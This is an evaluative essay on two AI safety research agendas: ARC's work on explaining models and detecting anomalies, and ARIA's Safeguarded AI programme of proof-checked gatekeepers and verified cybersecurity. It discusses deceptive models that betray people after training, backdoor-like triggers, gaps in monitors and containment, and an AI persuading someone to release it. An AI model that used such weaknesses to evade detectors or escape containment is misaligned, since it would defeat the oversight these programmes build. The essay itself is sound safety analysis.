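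In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided this problem into three challenges: defining "explanation" mathematically, finding explanations of important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case of a behaviour happened for the reason its explanation gives. ARC expected significant progress on defining and checking explanations within six months. It considered finding them the main technical risk.

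The definition proved much harder than that. In July 2023, when Filan (2023) interviewed ARC's Mark Xu, the researchers still hoped to define an anomaly using a formal theory of heuristic arguments, which are persuasive mathematical arguments that fall short of proof. ARC also described its work as trying to combine interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, with formal verification. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, reports that attempts to create a general formal language for heuristic arguments had made little progress and that ARC had given them lower priority.

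The forecast about checking was even less accurate, because anomaly detection still had no precise conjecture when Winer wrote three and a half years later. An outside researcher's *MAD Agenda* proposes some precise conjectures, but only as steps towards a solution. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors that look for unusual internal activity and found none that worked across all the models and tasks. Their result is evidence that the problem is hard, but they could not test ARC's own method, which does not exist yet.

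ARC's first experiments on rare behaviour were also disappointing. *Low probability estimation in language models*, from October 2024, compares ways of estimating how likely a small language model is to produce a particular rare word. Matolcsi (2025) points out in *Low Probability Estimation* that the method inspired by ARC's theory did worse than importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce the rare word and then corrects for that bias. In 2025 ARC made beating sampling its main goal.

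### Objections from former colleagues

Matolcsi worried most about where an explanation should stop. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". Nothing inside the network explains why a man with that name became president, so an explanation has to include this as an unexplained fact about the training data. But if explanations can include unexplained facts, one of them might be "the model behaves nicely when people ask it to", and the explanation could then miss that the model is deceptive.

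Requiring an explanation for everything creates the opposite problem, because the search can go deeper than what the model has learned. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. An algorithm that searches for the deepest explanation could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the deception. Matolcsi saw no way to direct the search to the right questions.

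ARC recommended Matolcsi's posts to its readers. In 2025 one of its researchers conceded that no realistic use of the theory could avoid the problem of facts that come from data. In 2026 someone who had just returned to ARC, almost certainly Christiano, replied more boldly that ARC will now explain everything in a purely computational system. In chess, for example, ARC should be able to predict how much less often a program wins after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. Unexplained facts would come only from outside data, and ARC would prefer the simplest ones. For example, it would prefer the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" to "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

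The 2026 reply also removes most of the problem of how to divide effort. ARC would learn one explanation of the whole network, about as large as the network itself, and leave the unstructured details for the estimator to compute. ARC would still have to decide which facts about the outside world to learn.

This reply weakens the objection only if ARC can do something harder than it had planned. Its writer accepts that the agenda now looks much more ambitious and says that the difficulty has moved to the early steps. That helps anyone judging the agenda, because ARC can't excuse a failure on chess by calling the value of a queen an unexplainable fact. Matolcsi thanked the writer but no longer felt close enough to the work to respond, so we don't know whether the argument would have changed Matolcsi's mind.

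The two remaining objections are that a detector might raise a false alarm or miss a real betrayal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines an honest AI that defends the diamond with tiny robots that never appeared in its training. A detector might flag this because the diamond stayed safe for a new reason. It might also miss a betrayal by a model that behaved well in training only to gain power later, because that model betrays people for the same reason that it used to obey them.

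The other objection concerns a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number, which nobody can yet calculate. Any range of inputs that people construct will give those factors a vanishingly small probability, so even a perfectly accurate estimate of the danger will be too small to affect training, and beating sampling doesn't solve this. Christiano hopes to find out what a model would do in conditions that nobody can create in a laboratory. That might help, but ARC has not shown how to do it for this case.

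Matolcsi gives ARC's ambitious plan a probability of about 0%, and reports that people at ARC usually gave it 10–20%. Matolcsi admits that, given the stakes, any higher figure would have been an argument for staying at ARC. This makes the 0% less useful as a forecast. Someone could reasonably leave ARC while still giving the plan a small chance of success.

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, became more favourable to its approach after leaving. Vaintrob had thought that ARC was confusing logic with statistics, but changed position after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Vaintrob had missed the importance of the no-coincidence principle, ARC's belief that if a program does something extremely unlikely for a random program, there is a reason in its structure. The reason may be logical, as when a program always outputs 0 because it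 checks cases of a true theorem, or statistical, as when a circuit tends to output 1 because it contains more OR gates than AND gates. A theory of such reasons therefore has to cover both logic and statistics.

Vaintrob still expects the principle to fail in its most general form because of Gödel's theorem and cryptography, and thought ARC's results were not yet exciting enough to show the approach was productive. So Vaintrob now accepts that ARC is asking a sensible question, which is a much weaker claim than that ARC will align AI. Vaintrob also advised ARC to study particular systems closely, which it later did with random networks.

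Both critics had trouble understanding the agenda from the inside. Even after more than a year, Matolcsi never felt able to explain it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. A funder who had only ARC's papers in 2024 would probably have understood it less, which is a reason to distrust both enthusiastic and dismissive reviews from that time.

### Progress or rescue

By Lakatos's standards, ARC's decision in 2025 to compete with sampling looks like progress. The earlier goal gave ARC no way to tell when its estimates were good enough, whereas comparing an estimator with sampling can show that it falls short. The new goal also built on cumulant propagation, which ARC had published in 2022, and ARC says the goal led it to the improvements that beat sampling. Also in 2022, ARC had listed some benefits it might achieve even if finding explanations proved too hard. One was a precise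 goal for interpretability with a way to measure success, and the matching sampling principle comes close to that.

The change also let ARC set aside the definition and the checking, where it had expected quick progress. ARC was open about this, and Winer describes the state of anomaly detection more harshly than many critics would. But a funder should count the 2022 forecast as a failure and trust ARC's next timetable less.

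ARC's 2026 claims are bolder than its earlier ones and harder to judge. It has no result yet for its claim about chess. If it spends the next few years on deeper and wider random networks, that work will matter only as preparation for another problem.

The no-coincidence principle is part of the hard core of ARC's research programme, and no single failure can refute it. Winer writes that when a simple heuristic argument gives the wrong answer, a more sophisticated argument will explain why. Matolcsi mentions the Hadamard conjecture, which is about square grids filled with 1s and −1s, as an awkward case. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC found no simple argument for it, so ARC has to believe that it is false or that someone will find such an argument. A research programme can continue with such puzzles unsolved. A funder should pay more attention to the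 estimators, because they can fail.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's large interpretability team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems on which it can measure progress by experiment. This makes ARC's work more neglected, which strengthens Kitcher's argument for funding it, unless its chance of success is close to Matolcsi's estimate of zero.

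### What Christiano's figures imply

Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at only about 10%. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is tractable. Suppose the first has a 95% chance of being true, and the second has a 45% chance if the first is true. The chance that both are true is then about 43%, so if they are, ARC would have roughly a 23% chance of completing the remaining work. It would have to make the methods automatic and efficient, extend them to models trained on real-world data, and reach the accuracy it wants before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the 45% is really 30%, the 23% rises to 35%.

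These goals don't include a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which is on Winer's list. ARC could therefore achieve all of them and still have work to do before anyone could align a model.

Cutting the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, Christiano's example of what ARC's next few years of work might achieve, removes 0.4 of the 20 percentage points, or 2% of the risk. If all of the benefit came through the 10% chance of success, then

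0.10 × share of the risk that success removes × ARC's contribution to success = 0.02.

ARC's contribution is the share of the 10% chance of success that depends on its work over those years. Multiplied by the share of the risk that success would remove, it comes to at most about 0.2, because Christiano also counts some smaller benefits. If success would remove half of the risk, ARC's contribution is at most 40%, and the chance of success without its work would be at least 6%. If success would remove 80% of the risk, the contribution is at most 25%, and the chance without the work would be at least 7.5%.

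Christiano writes that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that working now significantly increases the chance of success. His figure for how much ARC reduces the risk is consistent with both claims, but not with the strongest version of both. If success would nearly eliminate the danger and nobody else would achieve it, ARC should be expected to reduce the risk by nearly 10% of its present size, five times his figure.

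The calculation uses the average risk for the cases where ARC succeeds. But networks that are easy to explain may also be easier to control by other means. If the risk in those cases would have been only 10% without ARC's success, the same reduction of 0.4 points requires a product of 0.4, so ARC would have to be more important, or its success more complete, than the simple calculation implies.

ARC may also have less time than a plan lasting a few years requires. In November, Christiano said there was a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If ARC has no chance of finishing in those cases, it needs a 15% chance in the others to have a 10% chance overall.

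### A deadline without a named result

Christiano gave 6 to 12 months for discovering a failure, a period that ends between February and August 2027 if counted from August 2026. This is unusually soon for such an ambitious theory, but his forecast doesn't include a result whose absence would count as failure, and the "significant" probability he gave of finding out by then could mean 20% or 70%.

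The difference affects what a funder should conclude if August 2027 passes without bad news. Suppose ARC has a 10% chance of success and, if it is going to fail, a 50% chance of discovering and announcing this within the year. Hearing nothing would then raise the chance of success from 10% to about 18%. If the chance of discovering and announcing failure is only 20%, hearing nothing would raise the chance of success to about 12%. Either way, the estimate would remain low, and a funder would learn much more from a positive result.

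ARC has published a set of problems that could provide one. According to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters*, AlgZoo is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, and the largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32. Leading AI models have trillions of weights. Christiano says that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone".

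ARC would have to state exactly what counts as explaining a neural network. A reader of *Returning to ARC* says that a private tool can already calculate the accuracy of an AlgZoo network with 432 weights. The tool's answer, 0.953019, matches a sampling estimate to all six decimal places. Sampling would normally need tens of billions of runs to be that precise, so the two figures may not be independent.

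There has been little public news since August. In mid-November the newest post on ARC's blog was Winer's from June, and ARC does not seem to have published a paper since the one on random networks in May. This is weak evidence of trouble, because ARC had a working demonstration and a proof sketch for that paper in November 2025, six months before it appeared. A discovery made this autumn might not be public until spring.

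A funder could ask ARC to choose one AlgZoo network now, specify how accurate its estimates must be and how much computing it may use, and let an outsider choose the questions. ARC would also have to build the explanation with no more computing than the training took, since Christiano has said ARC would abandon a method that scales worse than training. If ARC could not do this by August 2027 for a network with a few hundred weights, the funder would have good reason to lower the 10%.

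## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, and the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, published the original plan in February 2024. The plan would have let people use a powerful AI system that nobody could explain or trust, as long as its work came with a proof that a simple program could check. ARC, by contrast, hopes to make neural networks safe by explaining them.

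Companies test an AI model by asking it a limited set of questions, or by having skilled users try to provoke it, and release it if the answers are good enough. Dalrymple started from the weakness of these tests, which can reveal a danger but can't rule one out, because users will try things the testers didn't. He wanted an upper limit on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite family of plausible situations.

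### The gatekeeper workflow

One of Dalrymple's suggested applications was balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. The work would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, covering matters such as how demand varies and how power stations respond. People audit every change to it.
2. They add a safety specification. For example, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
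3. A powerful AI, locked in a secure environment, produces a narrower AI system to control the grid, along with a proof that this controller meets the specification.
4. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the company installs the controller and keeps the powerful AI locked up.

Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper. Finding the proof may require an extremely capable AI, but checking it is mechanical, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

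ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to refute a common doubt. "Scaffolding" would build the language and software for models, specifications and proofs, and show that real-world safety can be defined formally. "Machine learning" would adapt leading AI models to do the modelling and proving, and show that provably safe systems can compete with ordinary ones. "Applications" would put a system into real use, to show that someone would want it.

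### What had to go right

Dalrymple's technical conditions match these three areas:

- Experts can describe a real system, and what counts as harm, in exact mathematics.
- AI can find proofs about such systems and train controllers that both satisfy them and outperform uncertified ones.
- Organisations will use the controllers in earnest.

The larger ambition was to change how the world develops AI, which added political conditions:

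- Gatekeepers can deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.
- Within 15 years, they can defend people against rogue AI well enough to make it safe to lift the restrictions.
- Until then, rival developers agree to use their most powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

Dalrymple modelled the last condition as a game in which two developers each choose either the safe design or mainstream AI. Scores run from 0 for an accident to 1 for winning the race with mainstream AI without an accident. Dalrymple assumed ten years of restrictions, during which the safe design would yield about 17% of the usual economic value, and gave mainstream AI a 50% chance of an accident and the safe design 0.6%.

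| A developer's score | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both developers choose the safe design, neither gains by defecting, because its payoff would fall from 0.66 to 0.51. But if both choose mainstream AI, a developer that switches alone sees its payoff fall from 0.28 to 0.08. So even complete technical success would only stabilise an agreement that already existed. On these figures, a developer should choose the safe design only if it is at least 57% confident that its rival will do the same.

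The result also depends on how dangerous the developers think mainstream AI is. Dalrymple set the chance of an accident at 50% as the least confident assumption, not as an estimate from evidence. With the other figures unchanged, the agreement is stable only if that chance is above about 34%. A developer who puts it at 10% would expect to score 0.89 by defecting. The plan therefore depended on rivals sharing a very pessimistic view of mainstream AI, and proving theorems about electricity grids could not convince them of that view.

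### When the model is wrong

The main objection to the plan is that a proof about a model guarantees nothing where the model is wrong. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster on the grid to 1 in 10,000 a year, but there is a 2% chance that the engineers left something important out of the model, in which case the chance of disaster is 10%. The overall chance is then about 0.21%, which is 21 times the proved limit. Making the proved limit ten times lower would reduce the overall chance only to 0.20%, because almost all the risk comes from what the model may leave out.

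Dalrymple anticipated the problem and planned several defences. The model can allow for a range of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the proof then has to cover them all. Once the controller is running, monitoring software checks whether incoming data still fit the model. A simple backup controller can take over when the system can't verify the main controller's next action in time. Dalrymple also wanted early applications in areas that scientists already understand well, where small measurement errors don't ruin the predictions.

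These defences would help, but they share some of the weakness they are meant to compensate for. A monitor detects only what its sensors record, perhaps too late to act. The backup's safety proof relies on the model too, so one mistake in it could make both controllers fail. Allowing for more possibilities makes the model more likely to include the truth, but also makes a useful guarantee harder to prove.

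The most convincing reply is to choose well-understood areas, but this greatly limits where the approach applies. Engineers know how a power grid behaves, but nobody has a comparable model of everyone who might talk to a general-purpose AI system. Still, even a wrong written model has an advantage over ordinary testing, because an auditor can find and correct the faulty assumption.

### Three conditions, three changes

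ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for all the machine-learning work, but it dropped the award close to the application deadline of 1 October 2025. Dalrymple explained why in an interview on 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities the programme needed now seemed likely to arrive soon without ARIA's help.

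The gatekeeper still needed AI that could write models and find proofs, but ARIA no longer needed to pay for it. The forecast looks right for proofs, since AI systems later produced computer-checked solutions to famous mathematical problems in 2026. Those successes are weaker evidence that AI can turn engineers' knowledge of a grid into an accurate model, a task that was also part of the cancelled work.

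ARIA then cancelled the second phase of physical-world applications. Under the June 2025 timetable, ARIA would have chosen two to four areas in July 2026 and had products or real pilots running by the end of 2027. It had sought about ten teams for the first phase, and it let existing projects finish. One team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of the processes they described.

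ARIA's explanation for this cancellation was that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk "dual-use" AI, which people can use for good or harm, might not become openly available. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way to offer customers powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That would have mattered most if companies were holding dangerous models back and looking for a safe way to profit from them, but they had less need of a gatekeeper once they were selling access anyway.

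The condition that failed was about what AI companies would do. ARIA did not report that controllers for physical systems were impossible to verify or that customers had rejected them, so the cancellation is little evidence against the technical idea. But it also removed the best test planned for that idea.

The remaining political condition was agreement between rivals, which Ammann thought had become less likely by May 2026. The programme therefore began its turn towards resilience with cybersecurity, and the software tools, which received the £18 million, would now have many more uses than controlling physical systems.

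The programme had also changed director. Dalrymple became its technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, took over. ARIA did not change the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives. ARIA described the move as Dalrymple's own decision, and it did not result from the failure of any condition of the plan.

### How ARIA stopped in time

ARIA avoided an £18 million mistake mainly because it had not yet committed the money. Its April 2025 call offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, and ARIA reserved the right to choose none of them for the main award. ARIA could also stop funding the software tools early. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a £14.2 million budget for the platform and its interfaces, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue.

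ARIA stopped early because of a conversation as well as a rule. Dalrymple already thought that probably no team would win, but had not realised that ARIA could abandon the selection so late. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. ARIA had planned to choose a winner by December, and Dalrymple expected to reject every team, so the conversation probably saved weeks of work rather than the £18 million. But it shows that a director can have the power to stop without thinking to use it. A funder could ask at fixed intervals whether to stop.

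ARIA had also required applicants to measure what off-the-shelf AI could already do on each objective, then predict how much their own work and general AI progress would each improve results over two years. If general progress accounts for most of the improvement, the grant buys very little. Researchers on any theory-first agenda could make the same separate predictions, which would be more useful than a prediction of total progress.

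ARIA's flexibility put some of the burden on applicants, whose full proposals could run to 50 pages and who needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. The cancellation also left gaps elsewhere in the programme, because the machine-learning organisation was supposed to approve the software requirements in May 2026 and maintain the code from autumn 2027. Ammann now lists long-term maintenance of the tools among the programme's open questions. Even so, ARIA was freer to change its plans than Japan's Fifth Generation project was.

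### From gatekeepers to firewalls

The revised programme serves part of the original goal. Dalrymple had always wanted verified systems to protect society from rogue AI, and secure software would help with that. But the first plan was also meant to persuade developers to keep their most powerful AI behind gatekeepers, and ARIA no longer expects that to happen in time. If the new teams build an excellent firewall, it will be evidence that AI can make proofs practical for real software, but not that developers would accept restrictions on their best models.

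The objection about models is less serious in cybersecurity, because people wrote the software and can describe its possible behaviour far more completely than that of an epidemic or an economy. In its May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA argues that defenders could therefore gain a lasting advantage, since an attacker can't exploit behaviour that a proof has ruled out. It cites an earlier American programme whose verified components withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter.

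The model can still differ from the real machine, partly because chip designers often specify a processor's behaviour only in hundreds of pages of prose, some of it ambiguous. ARIA also limits its claim to attacks made purely by sending data to a system, which it estimates account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even complete success would not prevent other attacks, such as those in which criminals trick an employee into revealing a password. For the same reason, a verified container for an AI system would not stop the AI from persuading someone to let it out.

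ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in practice, so it wants an independent red team to attack everything the builders verify. This answers the objection better than the 2024 defences did, because the attackers don't have to accept the builders' model. They can also fail the project every eight weeks, which makes the new direction look more like an honest change of plan than an attempt to rescue the old one.

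The new plan depends partly on the success of existing safety methods, to which the programme originally sought an alternative. Ammann's approach does not require blind trust in AI agents, because a checker can reject their faulty proofs. But agents will also help people write specifications, which no proof checker can assess. Ammann accepts that the benefit from AI depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and asks whether the programme should assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

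### Results since May 2026

So far the results are mostly funding decisions. In its May call, ARIA offered £20 million and planned to fund three to six building teams and one red team. By mid-October it was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims ranged from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has kept the call open for more building teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect lists 31 October as one cut-off date.

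Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building, one of attacks and one of review. Teams that started on 1 September, as planned, would have finished their first cycle in late October. ARIA does not seem to have published any findings from the attacks by early December.

The amount of software the teams verify will be evidence of how much AI speeds up verification. Before AI could help much, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. ARIA expects a typical team to have two to four people and at most 15 months. At the old rate, three people would verify about 1,300 lines in 15 months, so a team that verifies 50,000 would have shown a very large gain, provided the red team can't break the result.

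An earlier benchmark that ARIA cites gives some reason for optimism. General-purpose models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in one verification language, but only 27% in Lean. The models were given the specifications, whereas ARIA's teams have to write their own.

Under the 2025 timetable, the theorists were to hand over a complete definition of their modelling language in September 2026, so that other teams could build software around it. ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed at least 11 theory projects as active late that month, and ARIA does not seem to have said whether the handover took place. It may have moved the date when it changed the plan. The software teams were due to finish by September 2027 and the programme ends that December, so a long delay would leave little time to try the language on a real system.
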